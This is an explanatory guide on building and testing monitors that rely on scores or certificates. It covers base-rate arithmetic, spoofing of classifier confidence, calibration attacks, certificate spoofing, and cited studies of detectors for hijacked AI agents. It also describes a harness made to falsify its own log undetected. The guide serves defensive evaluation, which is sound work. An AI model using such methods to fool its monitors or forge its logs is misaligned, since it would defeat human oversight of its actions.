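# Designing monitors that check more than one signal: why a single score or certificate can be spoofed

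## What a monitor measures and what its user concludes

A monitor is a system that reads signals about something and decides whether to accept it, flag it or send it to a person for review. Spam filters and malware scanners are monitors. So is software that watches an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client or a web browser) and steps in when the agent's actions look wrong. A signal is one measurement or piece of evidence that the monitor reads. Many signals are numerical scores, such as a classifier's confidence, that the monitor compares with a threshold. Others are certificates, such as a digital signature on a photograph, that someone offers as proof that a thing has passed a check.

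Every monitor misses some bad cases and flags some good ones. An adversary can also spoof a monitor that relies on a single score or certificate, by producing an acceptable signal when the property it stands for is absent. Checking a second signal can help, but only if the builder knows what the first one established.

### Ten thousand uploads

Suppose a video platform screens 10,000 uploads a day and 100 of them are bad, say synthetic footage that the uploader passes off as real. A classifier scores each upload, and the monitor flags everything above a threshold the platform has chosen. At that threshold, it flags 90% of the bad uploads (the true-positive rate) and 1% of the good ones (the false-positive rate).

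| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad uploads | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good uploads | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All uploads | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 189 flags are right, a little under 48%. The monitor is wrong about just one good upload in a hundred, but there are 99 times as many good uploads as bad ones. The share of flags that are right is called precision, and it depends on the base rate π, the share of all cases that are bad:

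$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) work through the same rates for synthetic-image detectors in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* and reach the same answer. If bad uploads become ten times rarer, the monitor catches 9 of 10 and still raises about 100 false alarms, so precision drops to roughly 8% even though the classifier hasn't changed. Raising precision back to about 47% requires a false-positive rate of 0.1%, according to the figures in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026).

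*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* described the same problem in 2000. Its author, Axelsson, imagined a small computer installation with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson also cited studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false, and the upload monitor's share of false alerts is already past that point.

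The harm from false positives depends on what happens after a flag. Reviewing 99 false flags may take a moderator an afternoon, but wrongly deleting 99 accounts would be a scandal. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, such as a large bank transfer, which raises the base rate among the cases the monitor checks.

Published test results tend to hide the problem because test sets contain a much higher share of bad cases than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of monitors for AI agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. If half the cases in a test set were bad, the upload monitor's precision would be 99%.

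### What AUROC leaves open

Researchers often summarize a detector with one number, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random bad case scores as more suspicious than a random good one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

Here S⁺ is the score of a bad case and S⁻ is the score of a good one. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The formula includes neither a threshold nor a base rate, but a monitor in use needs a threshold, and its results depend on the base rate.

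For a monitor that outputs only yes or no, AUROC is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of good cases it accepts, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) explains. A monitor with the rates above, which flags 90% of bad uploads and 1% of good ones, therefore has an AUROC of 0.945. So does one that flags 99% of bad uploads and 10% of good ones. The second monitor catches nine more bad uploads a day but raises 891 more false alarms, and only one in eleven of its flags is correct.

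Monitors for AI agents show the same gap. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple detector of hijacked agents that reached an AUROC of 0.879. With the threshold fixed on training data and 2% of sessions under attack, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision also depended on the type of good sessions. It was 0.117 when all of them were ordinary and 0.039 when all of them were deliberately confusing. So to estimate a monitor's precision, a platform needs to know what kinds of good uploads it receives, as well as what kinds of bad ones.

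*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a starker case, in which a monitor reads a language model's internal activations to predict whether the agent will carry out an instruction planted by an attacker. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, yet at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 bad cases. The AUROC gave no reason to expect a detection rate of zero, though the exact rate deserves little weight because the sample was two short of Gao's planned minimum.

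The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one check. Gao calculates that a rate of 5% per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks of the same harmless task. If the platform split each video into ten segments and flagged the whole video whenever any segment crossed the threshold, a 1% rate per segment would produce about 950 false alarms a day instead of 99, assuming the segments' errors are independent, which they probably aren't.

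An operator therefore has to choose the operating point separately, usually by fixing a tolerable false-positive rate and setting the threshold on known good cases held out from training. Under Gao's formula, certifying a 5% rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent good cases, and certifying a 1% rate takes at least 299. The guarantee holds only while new good cases resemble those used to set the threshold.

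### The narrow statement and the broad conclusion

A flag shows only that one model gave one file a score above a threshold. The user infers that the footage is synthetic, though the arithmetic so far has treated the flag as if it established this. Jia and colleagues separate three inferences: from evidence about a file to signals, from those signals to a bounded claim they support to some degree, and from that claim to an action it justifies. Each can fail on its own. A score that justifies a second look at a video may be far too weak to justify publicly accusing its uploader.

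Certificates have the same structure, and there it is easier to overlook, because the narrow statement can be certain.

| Signal | What it establishes | What the user concludes | What else would have to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier's confidence | This model gave this input this number | The input is what the label says | The input resembles the test data, and nobody shaped it to score well |
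| A robustness certificate | No input within a stated distance of this one gets a different label | The label is right | The label was right to begin with |
| A signature on a file | The file has not changed since the holder of this key signed it | The content is true | The signer was honest and well informed, and kept the key safe |
| An attestation that a safety filter ran | This filter program processed this request and response on genuine hardware | The response is safe | The filter catches this kind of harm, and nobody has learned to get past it |

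Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made images that carried a technically correct robustness certificate and a wrong label. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, warn that someone who sees a valid signature must still trust the signer to conclude that the content is true.

An attestation is a signed statement, often backed by hardware, about which software ran or where an artifact came from. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built one for safety filters. A protected area of the processor computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the filter program as it loads, then signs a statement that ties this hash to a particular request and response. The user compares the hash with that of the published filter. When the researchers altered the filter's code,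 the attestation or the response, verification failed every time. But Llama Guard 3, one of the filters they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their tests, so a user who took a valid attestation to mean "safe" would often have been wrong. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one maker's version of this hardware, similarly explains that the measurement shows which code was present at launch, but not whether that code is correct or whether someone compromised it afterwards.

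### Error, breakage and spoofing

Even without an opponent, a signal can mislead because the monitor makes an error or because part of the monitor has broken. An opponent can also spoof the signal.

The ten misses and 99 false alarms in the upload example are honest errors, meaning that every part of the monitor worked as its builders intended and the answer was still wrong. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes the same kind of error in groups of validators that vote on whether to admit a proposal. A validator can follow every rule of the protocol and still endorse something invalid. Probabilities can describe such errors, but a shared cause can make several validators wrong at once, which complicates the calculation.

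A monitor can also fail because a component breaks. In *Silent Blindness*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated single faults in hardware malware detectors. The worst fault in one decision-tree detector cut the share of malware caught from 97.0% to 36.9%. Such a fault has the same effect whether it comes from a manufacturing defect, aging or an attacker tampering with the chip. It can also be hard to notice. If the upload monitor's true-positive rate fell from 90% to 35%, its daily flags would drop from 189 to 134, and an operator who didn't know the true answers might think there was less to catch that day. A random fault is less likely to do serious damage than one an attacker chooses, because only 3.9% of the possible faults in that decision tree lowered detection by five percentage points or more.

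Spoofing changes what an error rate means because an adversary can choose inputs that the monitor misses. The upload monitor's 10% miss rate is an average over the bad uploads in some test set. An adversary who finds one kind of upload in the missed 10% can send that kind every time. All 100 bad uploads then get through, and the 99 remaining flags are all false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues state that the precision formula assumes the distribution of scores within each class stays the same when the number of attacks changes. Spoofing changes that distribution, so the formula doesn't account for this failure.

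### What the adversary can see and touch

How far an adversary can push depends on access. The weakest kind gets no feedback at all: it submits something and never learns the verdict. Guesswork can still pay off. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that an attacker plants, and one detector's true-positive rate fell from 77% to 3%, because the detector had come to rely on length. (They measured only the scores, and did not check whether the padded attacks would still hijack an agent.)

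An adversary who can query a monitor can submit variants and observe the results. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to see its outputs. Platforms grant this access unintentionally, because uploaders learn the verdict when their upload goes live. If a platform also displayed the score, uploaders would learn how close each attempt came to passing.

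White-box access means full knowledge of the model or monitor, including its parameters. NIST classes adaptive attacks, in which the adversary knows the defenses and plans against them, as white-box attacks, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case. Full knowledge is a realistic assumption for the attestation scheme of Jin and colleagues, which works only if the filter is public, because users need something to compare the hash with. A dishonest developer can therefore practice against the filter freely and then present a valid attestation for a response that evaded it.

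The last kind of access is control of the records that the monitor reads. An adversary who has it doesn't need to know the threshold. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent's tools and also log what it did. They made one harness falsify its own log in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness also protected its log with a hash chain, which exposes later changes to earlier entries, and the chain verified on all 28 runs. It correctly showed only that nobody had edited the log after the harness wrote it. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Logs can also be wrong without an adversary. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls on 19 of 28 unmodified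 runs.

Copying the log elsewhere protects only past entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, acknowledges that once an adversary has taken over the host machine, the system can protect earlier entries but cannot guarantee that new ones are trustworthy.

### The order of the work

Someone building or judging a monitor does best to start by finding out what each signal guarantees, which means trying to get a good score for something bad. The result shows what a second signal has to cover, and a good second signal fails for a different reason from the first. The next step is to choose a rule for combining the signals, including what to do when they disagree. Labels also need checking, both the tags that mark a message or file as trusted and the answers attached to training and tuning examples, because an adversary who can write either may not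 have to spoof anything. The last step is to test the whole monitor against someone who knows its design, since one well-chosen input may fool two signals that each held up alone.

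## Testing whether a confidence score can be moved

A classifier's confidence score is a fixed function of its input, and an adversary supplies at least part of that input. The adversary can try variants of a file and keep whichever one scores best, without making the file any less harmful.

### A score with two features

Suppose the upload monitor scores each clip on two features, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One is a, the strength of the artifacts that video generators leave behind, and the other is n, the amount of camera-like noise. A logistic model turns them into a probability p that the clip is synthetic:

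$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 4a - 3n - 1$$

The monitor flags a clip when p is at least 0.5, which happens when z is at least 0. A synthetic clip with a = 0.9 and n = 0.1 has z = 2.3 and p = 0.91, so the monitor flags it. Its uploader then adds noise until n = 0.9. This lowers z to −0.1 and p to 0.48, so the monitor no longer flags the clip, even though its artifacts are unchanged. An uploader can easily add noise, so a noisy clip can be synthetic even though real footage may well be noisier on average.

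If z is linear and the uploader can change each feature by at most ε, z can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 7ε. An ε of 0.3 can lower z to 0.2 and p to 0.55, so the flag remains. An ε of 0.35 can lower z below zero.

The same sum shows why images are easy to manipulate. A 224-by-224-pixel color image contains 150,528 numbers. If a linear score gave them weights averaging 0.01 in size, changing each number by 1/255 (the smallest step in an ordinary image file) could move z by 5.9, enough to take p from 0.95 to 0.05. Neural networks are nonlinear but often close to linear around a given input. An adversary who has the parameters can calculate which small changes lower the score fastest.

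Good calibration doesn't prevent a spoofer from moving a score. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the clips that score 0.8 are synthetic. Like a miss rate, calibration is an average, and it fails for the clips a spoofer chooses, because every clip pushed down to 0.48 is synthetic, not just 48% of them.

### High confidence where there was no data

Doubling both features of the original clip also raises the logistic score p from 0.91 to 0.996, and further scaling brings it arbitrarily close to 1, although no training clip resembled these scaled inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a large family of neural networks, behave the same way. These networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged,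 so they divide the input space into finitely many regions and are linear within each. As almost any input is scaled up, it eventually enters one region and stays there. One class's score then outgrows the others without limit, so its confidence tends to 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same linear weights within a region.

Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides all the class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It can't help here, because a larger scaling factor cancels the constant.

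Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but a search within the allowed range gave much the same result. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its mean confidence was 0.95 on real test photographs and 0.83 on noise images. When they searched near each noise image for one that the network classified with higher confidence, the mean for noise rose to 1.00. The AUROC for telling photographs from noise by confidence was then 0.035, meaning that a noise image almost always scored higher than a photograph.

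Their remedy was to add noise images to the training data and penalize the most confident point near each one. Mean confidence on the searched noise fell to 0.11 and the AUROC rose to 0.999, without reducing accuracy. But on photographs that an attacker had altered slightly, the AUROC was 0.51, about chance. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, a 2023 follow-up, adds an extra class to the network and proves that confidence in the original classes cannot become arbitrarily high far from the data. This guarantee doesn't protect against an adversary who makes small edits to a real file, because the edited file stays close to the data.

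### Ten detectors, attacked directly

An adversarial example is an input with small edits that change a classifier's answer. After several attempts to classify these inputs correctly had failed, researchers tried to detect them instead, which amounts to adding a second score. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors against attackers who were unaware of the detector, attackers who knew its method but not its trained parameters, and attackers who knew both.

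Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers believed even against the unaware attacker, and all ten failed against the informed one. One detector, itself a neural network, recognized altered handwritten digits with 98% accuracy when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. They succeeded every time, and the average size of the edit rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

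The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and treated disagreement between runs as a warning. The researchers' first informed attack on it failed because their search minimized the wrong quantity, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. With a better choice, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, though on CIFAR-10 it needed edits about five times larger, which were still invisible. If the researchers had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

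Later work suggests that the problem is general and not limited to ten weak designs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that anyone with a detector robust to edits of size ε could build a classifier robust to edits of size ε/2. The classifier takes a suspicious image, searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If the suspicious image came from a clean original within ε/2, the search can find that original. Any other image it finds lies within ε of the original, so a robust detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong. The search is far too slow to use, but the proof offers a way to check published claims. For 12 of 14 published detectors, Tramèr showed that the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known, which is a good reason to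 doubt them.

Researchers have been slow to test detectors against attackers who know about them. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) reports that most evaluations still assumed the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and proposes training detectors on attacks aimed at them. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) repeats the point that detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them.

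### Changing the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Many systems use confidence to decide who looks at a case. A hospital might accept confident readings of a scan automatically and send the rest to a radiologist. An adversary can interfere with that rule without changing a single predicted class. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied edits of this kind. They measured the damage mainly with expected calibration error, which sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

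$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

They attacked two standard kinds of image classifier, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer, using images of everyday objects and German traffic signs. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results below are for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where the attacker could see only the model's outputs. Accuracy stayed at 88% throughout.

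| Attack | Effect on each prediction | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | Lowers confidence toward the runner-up class | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | Raises confidence toward 1 | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers it for right answers, raises it for wrong ones | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | Moves it toward a random target | 0.514 | 0.558 |

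The median attack took 43 queries or fewer. The maximum miscalibration attack requires the correct labels, which an attacker often has. With unlimited effort, the attack could push the calibration error to 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes, or about 0.99 here. The vision transformer did no better, with an error of 0.616 under the same attack. On traffic signs, the error for ResNet-50 rose from 0.019 to 0.419.

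The overconfidence attack looks the mildest in the table partly because of how calibration error is measured. The classifier was right 88% of the time, so raising every confidence to nearly 1 leaves an average gap of only 12 points between confidence and accuracy. For a monitor, this may be the worst of the four attacks, because a rule that sends everything below 0.9 to a reviewer would now send almost nothing, and the 12% of answers that are wrong would pass as near-certain. On another dataset, Caltech-101, the attack slightly lowered ResNet-50's calibration error, from 0.035 to 0.028, so an operator who watched only that number would have seen nothing wrong.

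*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes the reverse case in language models that state their confidence in words. Llama-3 70B was probably already overconfident, so attacks that lowered its stated confidence could appear to improve its calibration. Average calibration error is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of attack. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends underconfidence and overconfidence attacks to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, which the attacker targets by changing the links between nodes.

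Detecting the attacks directly is also harder than detecting ordinary adversarial examples. Obadinma and colleagues tried one detector that had an AUROC of 1.00 against an ordinary attack on the CIFAR-100 classifier and 0.52 against the overconfidence version of the same attack. But the results varied a lot. When the attacker used the traffic-sign model's gradients, all three detectors they tested had an AUROC of at least 0.87.

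Most of the defenses they tried were disappointing. With temperature scaling, calibration error under the maximum-miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100 was 0.643, no better than with no defense. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 0.431 but lowered accuracy by nine points. Three models from a public robustness leaderboard had calibration errors between 0.21 and 0.25, but their accuracy was only 62% to 69%, and their calibration was poor even before the attack. The best result for ResNet-50, 0.218, came from a method that raises low confidence scores, on the assumption that an accurate classifier is usually right. This helps when an attacker has lowered confidence in right answers, but it doesn't correct inflated confidence in wrong ones.

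Good calibration on clean inputs also doesn't reliably predict calibration under attack when the attack can change a model's answers as well as its confidence. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that choose actions from pages containing planted content. Models with low calibration error on clean pages had calibration errors of 6.9% to 52.8% on poisoned pages, with six of the eight combinations of model and planted content above 38%. In one condition, accuracy was 37% and mean confidence was 76%.

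### What a certified bound costs

Another approach is to prove a limit on what any attack can do, rather than test attacks one by one. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) first shows that edits of at most 2/255 per pixel value raised the calibration error of an ImageNet classifier from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing its answers. Training against ordinary adversarial examples reduced the damage, but the error still rose from 9.0% to 13.5%.

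Their method needs two guarantees about each prediction: no edit smaller than a radius R changes the class, and no such edit moves the confidence outside a range from l to u. A bound on the Brier score (the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness) then follows directly. The worst an attacker can do is push every right answer down to l and every wrong answer up to u:

$$\text{worst-case Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\Bigr)$$

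Take a right answer with confidence 0.9 and a guaranteed range of 0.7 to 0.97. Its contribution rises from 0.01 to at most 0.09.

Expected calibration error is harder to bound, because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into a different bin. Emde and colleagues use optimization to search for the worst assignment of predictions to bins, and they describe the result as approximate. The search may miss the true maximum, so the result is weaker evidence than the Brier bound.

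The guarantees take a lot of computation because they come from smoothing, which averages the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input. The experiments used 100,000 copies per image. Protection also weakens quickly as the radius grows. On CIFAR-10, the share of predictions that were provably correct fell from about 85% at a radius of 0.05 to about 36% at a radius of 1. Even with training designed for the purpose, the approximate worst-case calibration error rose from 10% to 47%. On ImageNet, that training made a difference of only 1 to 2%.

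A radius of 1 also covers only small edits. It measures the straight-line length of the whole edit, and changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common test budget, gives a length of 1.74, which exceeds the radius. The guarantee doesn't cover an uploader who crops a clip or generates a new one. It may be worth the resources it requires for a monitor with a narrow input format and a small, well-understood set of possible edits, but that seems unlikely for a video platform.

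### What hiding the score buys

An easier option is to keep the score secret, because exact scores can reveal how the monitor computes them. In the two-feature monitor, the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), equal z, a linear function with three unknown numbers. Anyone who knows the features of three suitably different clips and sees their exact scores can write down three equations and solve for the unknowns.

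Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proved the same for verifiers that estimate whether an image is real or which generator made it. The result applies when the verifier puts a simple scoring layer, or head, on top of a public feature extractor and publishes its full list of class scores. Recovering the head takes as many queries as there are features. In the experiment, 2,048 queries produced a copy whose scores differed from the original's by about 7 parts in 100 million. Attacks planned on the copy came within 0.003 of the target score that full access would have given. Attacks planned on a rougher copy, made from 128 queries, also succeeded every time, so the attacker did not need such precision.

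Retraining raised the verifier's AUROC for detecting fakes from 0.887 to 0.982, but edits of up to 8/255 per pixel value still succeeded every time.

Yao then compared three verifiers by how much they reveal. The table shows the share of edited images that each verifier accepted as the attacker's chosen class, again with edits of up to 8/255.

| What the verifier returns | Linear head | Two-layer head | Off-the-shelf detector |
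|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of scores | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One score | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| Top label only | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Yes or no | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Yes, no or abstain | 0% | 0% | 9% |

The attacker's success did not fall steadily as replies revealed less. The attack worked better against the linear head when replies gave only yes or no than when they gave the top label. An attacker with only 128 yes/no replies for training a copy and 128 for checking it still succeeded every time. The copies reproduced the verifier's probabilities poorly, but the attacker could still use them to find helpful edits, presumably because the copies and the verifier used the same public features.

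Abstention made a large difference. A verifier that refuses borderline cases accepts fewer images, and the attacks mostly failed to produce one it would accept. As Yao points out, this shows only that one attack method failed. The refused images still need some other check.

Keeping part of the verifier hidden, such as a secret key, can raise the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose any fixed attempt works against at most a share ρ of the possible keys, and each query returns one of M possible replies. Yao proved that after q queries the attacker's chance of success is at most $M^q\rho$. With yes/no replies and ρ of one in a million, the bound is about 0.1% after ten queries. After twenty, it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A limit of ten queries per account doesn't stop an attacker who uses several accounts.

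Yao also proved that even the best possible verifier, however private, can separate real images from edited fakes only as far as their distributions differ. If the allowed edits can make fakes statistically indistinguishable from real images, no score based only on the image can tell them apart. Nobody has measured this limit for realistic images. The experiments also used local copies of verifiers rather than live services, and most of those verifiers shared one family of features. Against a verifier trained directly on pixels, attacks planned on the public features made 45 of 117 fakes pass as originals, but made none of 122 originals look fake.

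### A test procedure

The first step is to list everything the score depends on and who can change each item. An uploader controls the pixels, the soundtrack, the length of the clip and probably its metadata. The platform records the account's age, but an adversary can wait or buy an old account. For the two-feature monitor, this step would already have shown that noise takes almost no effort to add.

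The next step is to find out who can see the score. It may appear in the public interface or in messages that explain a rejection, employees and contractors may see it in logs, and anyone can obtain it if the model is downloadable. Seeing only the verdict also counts as access, given the yes/no results. The tester should also record how many queries one determined person could make across all the accounts they could plausibly open.

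The tester next sets the adversary's budget, meaning which edits it may make, how many queries it may send and what it knows about the monitor. Limits on pixel changes are convenient, but a real uploader can also crop, re-encode or pad a clip. The tester also needs to check that any edited clip still does the harm, because an attack fails if it degrades the clip so much that nobody would believe it.

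The test should search within that budget for the largest change in score in each direction. Trying to lower the scores of bad clips tests for evasion, while trying to raise the scores of good ones tests whether someone could get a rival's genuine footage flagged. The first search should use full knowledge of the monitor, and the second only what an outsider would see. If the score hardly moves, the tester should change what the search is minimizing and try again before believing the result.

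A test report should give the outcome at the threshold the monitor will use. Carlini and Wagner recommend giving at least the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and it is useful to compare that rate before and after the search. For the upload monitor, the report might read, "The monitor caught 90% of bad clips without edits and 35% after edits of up to 2/255 and 500 queries." The report should also give the distribution of score changes, because a threshold that holds by a small margin may not hold at a slightly larger budget. The two-feature monitor's threshold, for example, held by 0.05 at a budget of 0.3.

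## Testing what a certificate actually guarantees

Unlike a score, which is only a number, a certificate comes with a definite statement and often a proof. Testing a certificate requires writing down that statement exactly, then looking for a bad input, file or package that can still carry the certificate. A bad item can carry a certificate because the statement is true but doesn't support the user's conclusion, because the certificate is attached to the wrong object, or because its issuer was careless or compromised.

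### How randomized smoothing certifies a label

Randomized smoothing is a popular way to certify that a label stays the same within a stated distance of an input, because it works with any classifier, including very large neural networks. It adds separate random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common label. The noise added to each number in the input follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

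Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large the certified distance can be. Suppose there are two classes, "real" and "synthetic", and the classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "real", where p is more than half. The proof then takes four steps:

1. An edit to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The smoothed label stays "real" as long as the classifier gives that label to more than half of the moved cloud.
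2. The proof uses nothing about the classifier except p, so it has to allow for the worst classifier that fits. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the edit, because a cloud that moves straight toward such a boundary loses "real" copies fastest.
3. Along the direction of the edit, the cloud is an ordinary bell curve. If a share p of it lies on the "real" side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the center, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies.
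4. More than half of the cloud stays on the "real" side until the center reaches the boundary.

The certified radius is therefore

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. An edit of length 0.4 could at worst lower the share of "real" copies from 90% to 68%, which leaves the label unchanged. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because some classifier with the same p changes its answer just beyond R.

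Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "real", the certifier can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.87, and the radius shrinks to about 0.56. The certificate has a small chance of being false, which the certifier chooses in advance.

### Certified and wrong

The derivation never uses the correct answer. The share p measures how often the classifier returns its most common label, and the proof holds even when that label is wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. At σ = 0.5, this classifier would get a radius of 0.34 for every input.

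Someone could exploit this in the two-feature upload monitor. It flags a clip as synthetic when z = 4a − 3n − 1 is at least zero, where a measures generator artifacts and n measures noise. A clip's distance to the boundary is |z|/5, which is exactly the radius that smoothing certifies for a linear classifier. Adding noise to the synthetic clip until n = 0.9 got it accepted, but with a radius of only 0.02, so a platform that required at least 0.3 would have caught it. If the uploader also blurs the clip until a = 0.4, z falls to −2.1 and the radius rises to 0.42, so the monitor accepts the synthetic clip with a valid certificate that meets the requirement.

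Ghiasi and colleagues appear to have been the first to spoof certificates for image classifiers. Their Shadow Attack searches for an edit that makes the classifier give the same wrong label to hundreds of noisy copies of the image, because more agreement among the copies gives a larger certified radius. It penalizes overall color shifts, abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, and edits that change red, green and blue by different amounts, so the result mostly looks like soft shading. In one case, a smoothed classifier labeled an image of a black swan as a hook and issued a large certificate.

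Such an edit has to be at least as long as the sum of the original and altered images' radii, because the two certified regions can't overlap. This is only a small obstacle. For average radii on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the minimum is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12, which an attacker could reach by changing every number in the image by about 5/255.

The table compares the mean radius of unaltered images with that of the wrongly labeled ones.

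| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images always had larger radii on average than natural images. On ImageNet, they had clearly smaller ones at the two higher noise levels, despite the paper's general statement that its attacks produced larger radii. One possible reason is that the ImageNet attack tried only ten wrong classes to save computation, and some of the hundreds it skipped might have given larger radii.

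A monitor could treat a small radius as suspicious. If the radii of genuine and attacked images each roughly followed a bell curve, this rule would have an AUROC of about 0.79 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 the AUROC would be about 0.25, far worse than guessing, because the attacked images there tend to have larger radii than the genuine ones. So a radius threshold might help on one dataset and do harm on another, and an operator can't tell which without running the attack.

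The problem also affects certificates that don't use smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CROWN-IBP, which certifies a label by calculating how far a small change to the pixels could change each layer's output. When the certificates covered changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, about 33% of attacked images were both wrong and certified, while only 28% to 29% of unaltered images were both right and certified.

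### Certificates as a guide for attackers

Publishing a certificate can also make an attack easier. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used certificates to find the smallest edit that changes a label, whereas the Shadow Attack looks for a large certificate on the wrong label. A certificate marks a region where no edit changes the label, so their search jumps just beyond it. Once the search finds a wrongly labeled image, it uses that image's certificate to move back toward the original as far as it can while the label provably stays wrong.

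On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the median successful edit had a length of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, a standard attack, and the search took about a quarter as long. On ImageNet, the median was 1.14, compared with 2.05 for PGD. But the new attack succeeded on only 63% of ImageNet images, against 82% for PGD, and the medians include only successes, so some of the apparent gain may come from leaving out harder images. These results don't break any certificate, and the typical edit on CIFAR-10 was still 56% longer than the certified radius.

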